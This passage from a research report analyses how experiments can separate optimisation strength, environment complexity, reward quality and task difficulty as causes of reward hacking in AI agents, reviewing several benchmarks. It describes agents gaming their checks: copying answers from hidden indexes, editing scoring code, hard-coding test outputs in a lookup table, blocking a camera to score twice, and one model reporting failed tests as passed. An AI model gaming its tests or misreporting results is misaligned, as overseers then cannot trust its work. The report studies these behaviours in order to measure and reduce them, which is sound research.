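where *R*₁ is the proxy and θ is no more than 90 degrees. For the shortest path and the detour, the left side is 0.1/√2, or about 0.07, and ‖*MR*₁‖ is about 0.95. Any angle above roughly 4.3 degrees is therefore enough for some true reward to prefer the detour. At 48 degrees the reversal happens with the vase but not with the plant. The angle limits which mistakes are possible without determining which ones occur.

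In environments too large for exact calculation, the distances are uncertain. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance by sampling in a simulated robot-arm task. A reward that differed from the original only by potential shaping had an estimated distance of 0.90, when the true distance is 0. The negated reward had an estimated distance of 1.71, when the true distance is 2. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order, but matching rewards across environments takes more than a correct ranking. If estimates are noisier in the larger environment, two rewards with equal estimated distances may have quite different true distances. The experimenter can check for this by including a shaped copy of the true reward in every environment and seeing how far its estimated distance is from zero.

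The experimenter can avoid relying on a single target by making reward quality a third factor. She builds a better and a worse proxy for each environment and tests both at every level of optimisation strength, as in the table of invented hack rates. She can then see whether the remaining interaction depends on the gap at which she matches. With two levels of each factor, the design needs eight cells.

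Making a worse proxy for the simple environment is difficult. If that environment has no vase, the proxy can't be made worse by ignoring the vase, so the experimenter has to introduce some other error, such as rewarding the robot for wandering. The gap between the proxy and the true reward may then be equally large in both environments, but the mistakes are of different kinds, which could itself cause a difference in hacking. The experimenter could instead put the same flaw in both environments, such as a vase on the shortest path that the proxy ignores, and create the complex environment by adding other objects. The experiment would then no longer test part of the complexity argument, because the added objects bring no new mistakes. Changing the proxy can also make the intended solution easier or harder to learn, so the experimenter has to check task difficulty separately.

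Keeping the code fixed and selecting only complex environments where the gap is unchanged biases the comparison, because these will tend to be environments where the extra objects don't matter much. Changing the proxy to reach the target keeps the environments representative, though the rewards may become artificial.

Whichever procedure she follows, the experimenter should report both the target quality and the quality achieved in every cell. A useful record would include the distance with its uncertainty, the reference distribution if the measure has one, and the variance of the proxy under the starting policy. She should also report the true reward of the policy with the best proxy score, if she can compute it, so that readers can see whether cells that match on average differ in their worst cases.

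The experimenter should measure the reward's quality before training, using the same reference policy at every level of optimisation strength. In *Correlated Proxies*, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward broke down once training moved the agent into states where the proxy was wrong. If she measured quality under each trained policy, the heavily optimised cells could appear to have worse rewards because their agents had hacked the proxy. Adjusting for that difference would remove part of the effect she was trying to estimate.

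## Telling environment complexity apart from task difficulty

Two environments can have equally good rewards but differ greatly in task difficulty, meaning how much search or work the intended solution takes. Task difficulty often rises as an environment grows. If agents hack more in the larger environment, it may contain more exploits, or agents may be using the same exploits more often because the intended solution now takes so much work.

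*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which a language-model agent receives a 50-megabyte log from a computer service and must list the requests that meet certain conditions. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model listed the files, found an index that the instructions did not mention, and copied the answers from it in two calls. Making the log ten times longer would slow the honest search but not the copying. Adding more indexes would give the agent more places to copy from without slowing the honest search. A larger environment is likely to have both a longer log and more indexes, so an experimenter who sees more copying there cannot tell which change caused it.

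### How difficulty can imitate complexity

A small extension of the search model shows how alike the two effects can look. Suppose each try finds an exploit with probability *e*, the intended solution with probability *h*, or nothing useful, and training settles on whichever it finds first. After *n* tries, the probability that it has settled on an exploit is

*e*/(*e* + *h*) × [1 − (1 − *e* − *h*)ⁿ].

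The table starts from an invented environment with *e* = 0.001 and *h* = 0.009 and changes one of these at a time.

| | Hack rate after 50 tries | Hack rate after 5,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 4% | 10% |
| Five times as many exploits (*e* = 0.005) | 18% | 36% |
| Intended solution five times rarer (*h* = 0.0018) | 5% | 36% |

After long training only the ratio of *e* to *h* matters, so both changes lead to the same hack rate. Compared with the original environment, the extra exploits produce an interaction of about 12 percentage points with optimisation strength, and the harder solution produces one of about 25. An experiment could therefore find the interaction predicted by the complexity argument even if the environment had no new exploits. The number of tries before training finds anything that scores well can help tell the two changes apart, since it averages 71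 with the extra exploits and 357 with the harder solution.

Complexity and difficulty don't have to rise together. A warehouse with 10,000 objects is complex, but a robot's task there is easy if its parcel starts next to the delivery hatch. A corridor with 20 positions and two buttons is very simple. But if one button moves the agent forward, the other sends it back to the start, and the correct button varies by position, an agent pressing at random reaches the end in about one attempt in a million.

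Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, report that tasks with larger datasets were probably easier. They gave seven language-model agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut, which raised the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. As the datasets grew from 100 rows to 100,000, the hack rate fell from 70.7 to 47.9 percent. Prasad and colleagues expect an honest pattern to be easier to fit in larger datasets, which is plausible because the smallest have only 80 training rows for 50 features. However, in one of the three tasks the labels are coin flips, so there is no honest pattern to fit. In another, where an identifier lets the agent look up part of the answer, the hack rate did not show the same downward trend.

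The measurement may also depend on the size of the public set. The language-model judges could count a submission as a hack because it did much better on the public set than on the hidden one. An agent that keeps the best of several guesses can produce a large gap by luck when the public set has 20 rows, as the smallest ones do, but not when it has 20,000. Extra rows are also a mild kind of complexity, because they add data without adding actions or tools.

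In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) kept difficulty equal by making every task impossible to solve honestly. They altered the tests in two collections of programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by hacking. One collection asks for a single function, and the other for a repair to a software project with many files. With one test altered per task, OpenAI's GPT-5 hacked 2.9 percent of the single-function tasks and 76 percent of the multi-file ones. A difference in honest success rates cannot explain this gap, because the rate is zero in both collections.

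Other differences between the two collections might explain the gap in hack rates. The agents had a full set of tools for the multi-file tasks and none for the single-function tasks. Changing only the prompt's wording moved GPT-5's hack rate from 92 percent to 1 percent on another version of the single-function tasks, which is a larger change than the gap between the collections. A contradiction is probably also easier to spot in one function than in a large project, so an agent may keep treating an impossible multi-file task as possible.

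### A benchmark with standard and hard variants

Thaman compares difficulty levels across 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The benchmark has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, searching logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps, each with a standard and a hard variant. Fixed rules scan the record of every run for exploits such as reading leaked answers, editing the scoring code or faking the output of an earlier step. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand and found three false alarms among the 50 the rules had flagged and no exploits among the 50 they had not.

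The median successful honest run took 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones. All 13 models hacked more often on the hard variants, by between 1.2 and 8.4 percentage points. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, never hacked on the standard variants but did so 1.8 and 1.2 percent of the time on the hard ones. Thaman concludes that the post-training of such models suppresses hacking only below a "complexity threshold", beyond which honest solutions stop being tractable. In this report's terms, that would be a difficulty threshold. But two variants aren't enough to distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise. Although the agreement between 13 models is impressive, they all faced the same four families of tasks, so a single new opportunity to hack in the hard variants could have raised all 13 rates.

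Hard variants have two to ten times more data, more decoys, tighter time and memory limits, more adversarial inputs, stricter output formats and more hidden checks. These changes are hard to reconcile with Thaman's claim that the available exploits are the same in both variants. Only the tighter limits seem to change difficulty alone.

The decoys are the clearest problem, because elsewhere the paper lists them with cached answers as information an agent might exploit. One defence Thaman tested removes this material and lowered the average hack rate from 6.5 to 4.1 percent. The defence also removes other files, so the decoys' share of the effect is unknown, but adding more decoys could plausibly raise the hack rate.

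Stricter formats should work in the opposite direction, since they make it harder to pass with a nearly empty answer. They are part of another defence, which lowered the rate to 3.8 percent. More hidden checks could increase hacking if they leave agents unable to verify their own results. When agents had to complete several steps in a row, hacking increased sharply at chains of five, and Thaman attributes this to the fifth step being the first whose result agents cannot verify. The hard variants therefore change the exploits as well as the difficulty, and it isn't clear whether exploits became easier or harder to use overall.

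Longer runs also give an agent more chances to hack, even if exploits are no more attractive. If every tool call had the same small chance of being an exploit, a hack rate of *P* in 12-call runs would become 1 − (1 − *P*)^(23/12) in 23-call runs. This calculation is not in Thaman's paper, and it treats the two medians as typical run lengths, so it is only a rough check.

| | Standard | Hard, predicted from run length | Hard, observed |
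|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.9% |

Run length alone could account for the whole increase in hacking among the models that hack most, but hacking among the models that rarely hack rose by more than run length predicts. Either the harder work made exploits more attractive to those models, or the decoys tricked them. Thaman's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

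### The benchmark's closest two-by-two

The DeepSeek models come closest to a crossed design. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data, but V3's later training relied mainly on imitating example answers, while R1-Zero's used only reinforcement learning. If we treat more reinforcement learning as a proxy for stronger optimisation and the hard variants as a proxy for a more complex environment, the results form a two-by-two table.

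| | Standard | Hard | Increase | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | +3.3 points | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | +8.4 points | 1.8 |

The difference of differences is 8.4 − 3.3 = 5.1 points, in the direction the complexity argument predicts. The odds of a hack are the number of runs with a hack divided by the number without one, and the odds ratio compares the odds in the two variants. Hard variants multiply V3's odds by 6.7 but R1-Zero's by only 1.8, so the interaction is negative by this measure. The search model predicts this dependence on scale, which appears in much of the benchmark. For example, o3's hack rate rises by more points than GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o's odds rise by a larger factor.

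With about 240 observations in each cell, neither measure would clearly show an interaction. The 95 percent interval for the difference of differences would run from about −2 to +12 points. The ratio of the two odds ratios is 0.26, with an interval from about 0.04 to 1.6, where 1 means no interaction. These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the steps of one task as independent.

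The true number of observations is hard to establish. Thaman reports ten instances of each task family per model and counts each step as one observation, which gives 4 × 10 × 6 = 240. Another 35 chains of steps bring the total to 275. The published intervals fit this total. For a model with no hacks, 275 observations give an upper limit of 1.3 percent, as Thaman reports for the two Claude 4.5 models, whereas 240 would give 1.5 percent.

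V3's hack rate of 0.6 percent does not fit 275 observations, because one hack would be 0.4 percent and two would be 0.7 percent. Its rates for single families, which range from 0.4 to 0.8 percent, are further off. A family has only 60 steps, so one hack would be 1.7 percent. Even if all 35 chains were added to one family, one hack would be about 1.1 percent. The rates must come from more observations than the paper describes, or from weighting that it does not explain. The paper also gives no separate count for the hard variants.

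With 1,000 observations per cell, the same four rates would give a difference of differences between about 1.5 and 8.7 points, and a ratio of odds ratios between about 0.1 and 0.65. The interaction would then be clearly positive on the difference scale and clearly negative on the odds-ratio scale, so the conclusion would depend on which scale is used.

Even with better counts, this comparison would not test optimisation strength. V3 and R1-Zero differ in their entire post-training, including what each learned about how to behave from examples, which is why Thaman calls the comparison observational. Neither model trained on the benchmark's scores, so the table compares how two finished models behave and does not show what happens when training optimises one proxy reward more strongly.

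### Games with adjustable difficulty

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* varies difficulty more cleanly, using one setting with five levels in each of its three games. In Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden five-letter word, the number of guesses falls from six to two. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, the number of disks rises from three to seven. In the 15-puzzle, a board of sliding tiles, the number of random moves separating the starting position from the solution rises from 5 to 50. In every game, the agent could read a planted file containing the solution or exploit a planted bug in the game's code. Each of five models played each game ten times at every level, and across these 750 plays, hack rates generally rose with difficulty.

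Wordle comes closest to changing difficulty alone. The hidden word, the files and the bug are the same at every level. According to the instructions, looking through files does not use up turns, so removing guesses makes honest play harder without making the planted answer harder to look up. The 15-puzzle comes almost as close, because extra shuffling changes the starting position but not the board or the possible moves.

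In the Tower of Hanoi, adding disks increases both environment complexity and task difficulty. Going from three disks to seven raises the number of legal arrangements from 27 to 2,187 and the shortest solution from 7 moves to 127. The bug lets the agent put a larger disk on a smaller one, so it can move every disk but the largest to the spare peg and then rebuild the stack on the target. This takes 5 moves with three disks and 13 with seven. Adding disks creates no new exploit, but it increases the number of moves this one saves from 2 to 114.

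Ten games are too few to estimate any one model's hacking rate precisely at one level. If the model hacks in five of them, the 95 percent interval for its true rate runs from about 19 to 81 percent. The trend across levels, models and games is better evidence than any single rate.

An appendix instead varies how hard the exploit is to carry out. The agent plays Wordle and can cheat by reading the solution file. There are six difficulty levels, with 30 trajectories for each model at each level. At the easiest level, the instructions tell the agent where the file is. At higher levels, the file is deeper in the folders and surrounded by more decoys, and at the hardest level it is also encrypted. The hack rate fell steadily as the exploit became harder. Two of the five models hacked every time when told the file's location and never otherwise.

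Unlike Thaman's decoys, these lead nowhere and only hide the real exploit. The result therefore fits the dilution in the search model, although depth and encryption changed along with the clutter. Because the two experiments were separate, they do not show whether a harder game makes an agent search longer for a well-hidden file. This matters because a more complex environment may well have both a harder task and better-hidden exploits.

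With enough training, models can learn even exploits that are hard to work out. In an experiment in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), models learned to use a loophole that was either direct or took one, two or three further steps to work out. Loopholes with more steps took longer to learn, but the models reached nearly the maximum reward in every case. A comparison of the models would therefore show a large effect of exploit difficulty early in training and almost none later.

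### When harder tasks bring less hacking, and why they may bring more

Harder tasks do not always lead to more hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic puzzles that they could either solve or cheat on by editing the problem or its test. The researchers then gave the models ordinary programming problems and measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so through an exploit, such as hard-coding the expected answers. For one model, the share was 38 percent on HumanEval, a standard set of short problems, and 14 percent on harder problems from LeetCode.

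Khalifa and colleagues describe the lower rates as consistent with the greater difficulty. They count hacks as a share of passing solutions, which makes the result more surprising, because fewer honest solutions should pass on hard problems and the share of hacks should rise. Perhaps passing hacks are also harder to write for those problems. The two collections differ in other ways too, so the comparison shows only that greater difficulty can raise or lower the hacking rate when nobody controls the difficulty of the exploit.

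The same study also shows that task difficulty is not always necessary for exploits to appear. Some models started using exploits when their true reward stopped improving, as one would expect if solving the task honestly had become too hard. Others switched to exploits from correct solutions they could already produce. The search model above does not allow for this switch, because it assumes that training keeps whichever solution it finds first.

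Difficulty may also affect hacking through repeated failure, apart from any comparison of effort. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern in the internal activity of three language models that strengthens as reports of failed attempts accumulate. They weakened this pattern in one model, Qwen3.6-27B, while it worked on an impossible programming task. A moderate reduction lowered the hack rate from 97 to 39 percent, although the task and the exploits were the same. The model still pointed out that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. A stronger reduction stopped the hacking, but at that level the model was largely unable to recognise failure and often reported that failed tests had passed.

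This is good evidence that something other than the available exploits can change the hack rate, at least in one model. In another, GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was as strong in honest failures as in hacks. If failures themselves affect the hack rate, two tasks with the same success rate could still lead to different hack rates, because one may involve many more failed attempts before the agent succeeds.

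### Separating the two in an experiment

An experimenter can match the simple and complex environments on honest success rate, the share of runs in which an agent completes the task as intended when no exploit is available. She blocks the known exploits, gives the same reference agent the same budget in both environments, and adjusts a setting such as the starting distance until the agent succeeds equally often in both. Then she restores the exploits and runs the main experiment.

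She should not estimate this rate from the runs without hacking, because the more an agent hacks when it is struggling, the easier the task appears in those runs. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports such a figure, the hack-free win rate, which is the share of games without a hack that the agent wins. Suppose an agent plays equal numbers of easy and hard games and can honestly win 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones, so its honest success rate is 50 percent. If it hacks 80 percent of the hard games and none of the easy ones, most of the games without a hack are easy, and its hack-free win rate is about 77 percent.

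Environments matched for difficulty at one level of optimisation strength may not be matched at another. For example, two environments could both have an honest success rate of 50 percent after 1,000 training steps, then reach 95 and 60 percent after 10,000. The strongly optimised cells would then differ in difficulty, which could produce an interaction by itself. Adjusting the environments again at the higher level would not help, because the environments would then change along with optimisation strength. It is better to look for pairs of environments whose honest success rates stay close throughout training. Environments with equal success rates can still require different amounts of effort, so the experimenter should also record the number of actions and failed attempts.

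Another approach is to add complexity away from the intended path. If the cleaning robot's new sinks are in a side wing that it has no reason to clean, the shortest honest route stays the same length. The robot may still lose time exploring the wing before it learns the route, so the experiment also needs a version where the wing contains only neutral additions. This design probably underestimates the effect of new exploits, since a real building would have some beside the robot's route, where the robot is more likely to find them.

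Making difficulty a separate factor is the most informative approach. With two levels each of optimisation strength, complexity and difficulty, the experiment has eight cells, and the experimenter can estimate the interaction between strength and complexity separately for easy and hard tasks. Changing the difficulty should not change anything else about the environment. In Wordle, for example, the experimenter can vary the number of guesses. The experimenter should also avoid tasks so hard that almost every run ends in a hack. The programming task's hack rate was 97 percent, which left almost no room for another factor to raise it.

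Testing at a single difficulty level could mislead her even if she matched the difficulty perfectly. In the invented environment from the start of this section, multiplying the number of exploits by five raises the hack rate after 5,000 tries from 10 to 36 percent. When the intended solution is five times rarer, the same change raises it from 36 to 74 percent. The effect of complexity is therefore 26 percentage points at the lower difficulty and 38 at the higher one.

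Controlling for difficulty in these ways removes part of complexity's effect if complexity causes harm partly by making the task harder. A company that moves its agents from small logs to large ones gives them longer searches as well as more files. If the longer searches cause the hacking, a comparison matched on difficulty would suggest that the move is safe, but hacking would still rise. As with the quality of the reward, the experimenter can estimate both effects by running the complex environment twice, once as it is and once adjusted to match the difficulty of the simple one. The adjusted version may be artificial, such as a very large log with every relevant entry near the top. Where a larger environment makes the honest task easier, as more data may have done in BAITBENCH, matching removes that benefit and makes complexity look more dangerous than it would be in use.

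Knowing which effect dominates would help a laboratory choose its precautions. It should find and close exploits if new ones are the main cause of hacking, but if the main cause is difficulty, it may get further by giving agents more time or a way to stop without cheating. Zhong and colleagues gave agents such a way to stop on impossible multi-file tasks, by letting them flag a task for human attention and end the run. GPT-5's hack rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, although the available exploits had not changed. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

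## Experiments that have crossed some of these factors

No published experiment appears to vary both optimisation strength and environment complexity while keeping reward quality fixed, let alone task difficulty. A few studies have crossed some of these factors, and those closest to this design used artificial environments small enough to solve exactly.

### A grid of small decision problems

Karwowski and colleagues first crossed all their settings in one large experiment. The environments were the square grids, random environments and trees of various sizes, plus a gridworld with a cliff that the agent can slip off. They crossed these with four values of the discount factor, which sets how much future reward counts, and five levels of sparsity, the share of reward values set to zero. In each environment they mixed a true reward with a second random one in ten proportions, and they optimised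 every resulting proxy at 27 levels of pressure.

This gave 30,400 data points, each a whole curve of true reward against optimisation pressure. In 19.3 percent of them, the true reward peaked and then fell as the pressure kept rising. The size of the fall, or drop, is the highest true reward at any pressure minus the true reward at the highest pressure. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so a drop of 0.2 is a fifth of the available range. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the results treat a fall as a positive number.)

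The drop in true reward from its peak to its final value already compares two levels of optimisation strength, so relating that drop to the size of the environment tests an interaction. Suppose the true reward peaks at 0.80 in both a small and a large environment, but ends at 0.78 in the small one and 0.60 in the large one. Optimisation past the peak then lowers the true reward by 0.02 in the small environment and 0.20 in the large one. The gap between these drops, 0.18, is a difference of differences like the one in a two-by-two table, except that the weaker level of optimisation is wherever the true reward happened to peak.

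The drop is zero whenever the true reward never falls, so it misses some interactions. If stronger optimisation raised the true reward from 0.5 to 0.9 in a small environment but only from 0.5 to 0.6 in a large one, both drops would be zero, even though the extra optimisation helped far less in the large environment. The drop also measures lost true reward, not the number of exploits.

Karwowski and colleagues could not get good results by relating the drop to individual settings in this dataset. They explain that it had too few data points for each setting and that several settings changed together. The 30,400 curves come from only 1,520 runs, because each run used ten proxies and two methods of applying the pressure. The listed settings make about that many combinations, so each combination had roughly one sampled environment and one pair of random rewards.

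Some of the factors are confounded with the type of environment. Every gridworld has five actions, every tree has two, and the random environments have two to four, so comparing environments by number of actions largely means comparing types of environment. Only the random environments and the deepest trees have more than 196 states. A larger dataset with the same settings would have had the same problem.

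### Varying one setting at a time

They replaced the grid with a series of smaller experiments. The base was a random environment with 8 to 64 states, 2 to 16 actions and 1 to 4 terminal states, and each experiment varied one setting across its own range. Every data point contains a comparison across optimisation strengths, so the design can show whether size changes the effect of strength, even though varying one factor at a time normally can't reveal interactions. Because the proxies differ in their distance from the true reward, the data could also show whether size matters more when the proxy is poor, but the paper does not report that comparison.

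| Setting | Correlation with the drop |
|---|---|
| Number of states (extended to larger environments) | −0.012 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 |
| Sparsity of the reward | −0.09 |
| Discount factor | +0.07 |
| Projected angle between proxy and true reward | +0.29 |

The number of states had no significant relation to the drop (*p* = 0.26). The estimated slope is more informative than the correlation because it limits how large a missed effect could be. In the extended experiment, the average drop was about 0.02, and 100 extra states would raise it by at most about 0.0002, based on the 95 percent interval. An earlier version with fewer states was less precise, and going from 8 states to 64 could have lowered its average drop of about 0.03 by up to 0.010 or raised it by up to 0.004.

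Drops were slightly smaller when there were more actions, the opposite of what the complexity argument predicts. Karwowski and colleagues call the impact of the number of actions surprisingly significant, but they can only mean statistically significant. On their fitted line, going from 2 actions to 16 lowers the drop by about 0.0015, or 0.15 percent of the reward's range.

Even the statistical significance is doubtful. The caption gives a sample size of 1,000, but a correlation of −0.06 needs about 9,000 data points to reach the reported *p*-value of less than 10⁻⁸. The most likely explanation is that the data cover 1,000 environments with ten proxies each. Proxies in the same environment share its transitions and both of its random rewards, so they are not independent observations. With 1,000 independent observations, the same correlation would have a *p*-value of about 0.06.

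The quality of the proxy mattered much more. If the angle is in radians, as the formulas suggest, each extra 30 degrees between the proxy and the true reward adds about 0.0125 to the drop. The true reward also peaked at higher pressure for better proxies, with a correlation of −0.34 between the angle and the pressure at the peak. These are the clearest interactions in the study between optimisation strength and reward quality, and they agree with the idea that a better reward can be optimised harder before the true reward falls.

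The experiments show no sign that the true reward falls more often in larger environments, although the paper's explanation of why it falls also gives some reason to expect this. As the optimisation pressure rises, the policy moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest, until the probability of some action in some state reaches zero. The policy then has to turn, because the probability can't go below zero, and the true reward may start to fall at each turn. A larger environment has more probabilities that can reach zero, so it might have more turns and more falls. Perhaps the experiments don't show this because each turn matters less when there are many of them.

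### What random environments leave out

This null result is about the best evidence available on size, but there are several reasons to doubt that it tests what people mean by the complexity argument.

In a random environment, adding states gives the agent less control. Karwowski and colleagues sample the transitions uniformly, so each action spreads its probability over all the states. If the rewards of the states have standard deviation σ, and there are *n* states, then the expected reward of an action's next state varies between actions with a standard deviation of

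σ / √(*n* + 1).

With 8 states, the choice of action shifts the next reward by about a third of σ. With 64 states, the shift is only about an eighth of σ, because each action averages over many more outcomes. (This calculation is not in their paper, and it ignores the few terminal states.) Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 hides the difference. Adding sinks to the cleaning robot's building has the opposite effect, since each new sink adds something the robot can deliberately do.

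The mixed proxies are also flawed in a different way, because they are slightly wrong almost everywhere rather than only where the designer forgot something, such as the vase. The mixing proportions are the same at every size, so a larger environment doesn't give the designer more to forget. Wang and Huang's model predicts no interaction under those conditions, so the null result fits their view that complexity does harm by worsening coverage, but it also fits the view that complexity does no harm.

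Reward quality was not exactly constant, either, because the same mixing proportions give a different spread of angles at each size. The angle affects the drop much more than anything else Karwowski and colleagues tested, so a small shift in the angles could hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one. They recorded the angles, so they could have compared environments of different sizes at the same angle.

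The choice of optimisation algorithm also limits these experiments. They used value iteration, which considers every action in every state on each pass, so it can't overlook an exploit in a large environment. In terms of the search model, the experiments cover whether an environment contains something harmful that the proxy favours, but not how likely training is to find it. If stronger optimisation matters mainly because it searches longer, these experiments could not have shown that effect.

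### A camera, a hole and a planning horizon

The positive correlation with the discount factor means that far-sighted agents had slightly larger drops. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studied far-sightedness directly and crossed it with the size of the environment. The paper mainly concerns a training method in which an agent learns only from its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of each action, so it has no incentive to prepare a hack whose reward comes several steps later.

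One of their test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera at the other end of the bottom row points at the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can instead block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The proxy gives 1 point for each box in the hole. The true reward gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each later one, so the exploit scores 2 by the proxy and 0 by the true reward, apart from a small penalty for each step.

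The agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead over which it adds up reward, ranged from 1 to 50. In the standard 4-by-4 grid, agents with a horizon of one step and accurate approval did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. An appendix crosses the horizon with several grid sizes and several amounts of random noise in the approval.

Farquhar and colleagues call the results qualitatively similar across grid sizes. A larger grid required a longer horizon for both the intended solution and the exploit, because the boxes had to move further. Farquhar and colleagues don't estimate an interaction, and an example shows that its sign would depend on which horizons they compared. Suppose the intended solution takes 5 steps on a small grid and 10 on a large one, while the exploit takes 12 and 24. Suppose the agent gets no approval and does the most rewarding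 thing that fits within its horizon.

| Horizon | Small grid | Large grid |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | Neither | Neither |
| 8 steps | Intended solution | Neither |
| 15 steps | Exploit | Intended solution |
| 50 steps | Exploit | Exploit |

Lengthening the horizon from 3 steps to 15 raises the hack rate from 0 to 100 percent on the small grid and leaves it at 0 on the large one, an interaction of −100 points. The interaction is +100 points from 15 steps to 50, and zero from 3 to 50. If the horizon were measured as a multiple of the exploit's length, the two grids would behave identically. In the real experiment the agents start from random positions, so the hack rates presumably change more gradually, but the same problem would arise.

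A second variation changes only the difficulty of the exploit. The grid now has four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needs one, two or three of them to block the camera. When the exploit required more boxes, agents started to hack only at longer horizons. The grid, the boxes and both rewards stay the same, so the experiment cleanly crosses horizon with exploit difficulty. The result fits other evidence that hiding an exploit well protects only against weak optimisers.

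Neither variation adds a new exploit. The larger grids add empty squares, which is much like a neutral addition except that it also lengthens the task. They test whether complexity makes exploits harder to reach. To test whether complexity also creates more exploits, an experimenter could keep the grid the same size and add more objects that can block the camera.

The horizon is also an imperfect measure of optimisation strength. It changes which plans the agent considers, but value iteration finds the best plan for every horizon. A longer horizon usually, but not always, brings more proxy reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which looking two steps ahead instead of one lowers the agent's total reward from 91 to −91, because the path that looks better after two steps turns out badly later. It would be safer for an experiment on strength to report the proxy reward the agent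 earned at each horizon.

### Project size and search effort in programming tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks much closer to the environments in which people worry about reward hacking than grids and random transitions are. It gave language-model agents 30 programming projects to build, ranging from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). An agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. Hidden tests then use several features together, as a real user would. The proxy reward is the share of visible tests passed, and the share of hidden tests passed stands in for the true reward. The gap is the difference between the two shares.

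One agent's C compiler passed 97 percent of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. The agent had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and its own compiler returned the stored output whenever an input matched one in the table. Earlier in the same run, the search had produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search discarded it because the lookup table had a better visible score. If the search had ended before it found the table, it would presumably have delivered the genuine compiler.

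These experiments vary both factors, using project size as a rough measure of complexity. For optimisation strength, the agents revise the program and run the visible tests at each step, following one of three search strategies. The first repeatedly revises a single program, the second does the same but saves the best version so far, and the third branches out from the most promising version.

The gap grew with project size, and its 90th percentile, which describes the worst cases, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. No project under 10,000 lines had a gap above 21 points, while the largest gaps among projects over 25,000 lines reached 100. Size explains only part of the variation (*R*² = 0.21).

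The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search and grew late in the search for some agents, and the worst cases often became worse. The effect of search strategy depended on the agent. OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap when the search kept the best version so far, while OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest gap under the branching search. Claude Code's gap was between about 43 and 48 points under all three strategies.

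Zhao and colleagues report the gap by project size with all the runs pooled, and by search step with all the projects pooled, so the published results don't show whether additional search widens the gap more in large projects. Plotting the gap against search steps separately for small, medium and large projects should give a first estimate of this interaction without any new experiments.

That estimate would be of complexity's total effect, because the reward gets worse as the projects grow.

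| Project size | Average lines of code | Average number of visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| Medium | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Large | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The large projects have nine times as much code as the small ones but almost the same number of visible tests. This is close to the situation Wang and Huang describe, in which evaluation does not keep pace with the number of things that can go wrong. Zhao and colleagues similarly explain the trend by saying that connections between features multiply much faster than tests of single features. Their result is therefore good evidence that larger projects have larger gaps when nobody improves the reward to match, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if somebody did.

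A separate experiment varied reward quality by adding visible tests that combine features, and then harder ones comparable to the hidden tests. The combined tests cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for a database project, but the gap rose by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed for several other projects. The database and the compiler are both among the large projects, so size alone doesn't predict whether better tests help.

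Task difficulty also changes. Hidden tests that combine features are harder to pass than visible tests of single features, so an agent that tries to meet the full specification could still show a large gap on a hard project. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as reward hacking because the specification already requires everything in the hidden tests. But when they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits such as the lookup table. Most failures came from features that worked alone but not together. These failures count as exploits in the loose sense, but they look much more like ordinary unfinished work.

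Zhao and colleagues also tested another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision using a different collection of tests. It passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues see this as hacking of the other collection. Since nobody had optimised this compiler for SpecBench, the result also suggests that some of the gap doesn't come from optimising the visible tests. An experimenter should therefore subtract a baseline of this kind before attributing the rest to search.

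The clearest effect of search effort comes from an earlier study, included as an appendix to the same paper, in which agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The proxy was the speed of the program alone, and the true measure was the speed of a full training job that used it. The share of tasks with a gain in the proxy exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Some of these cases are probably harmless, since a faster program may not speed up the whole job if it wasn't the bottleneck. The tasks were all of one kind, so the study doesn't show whether the effect of optimisation strength varies with environment complexity.

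### A full crossing without a complexity factor

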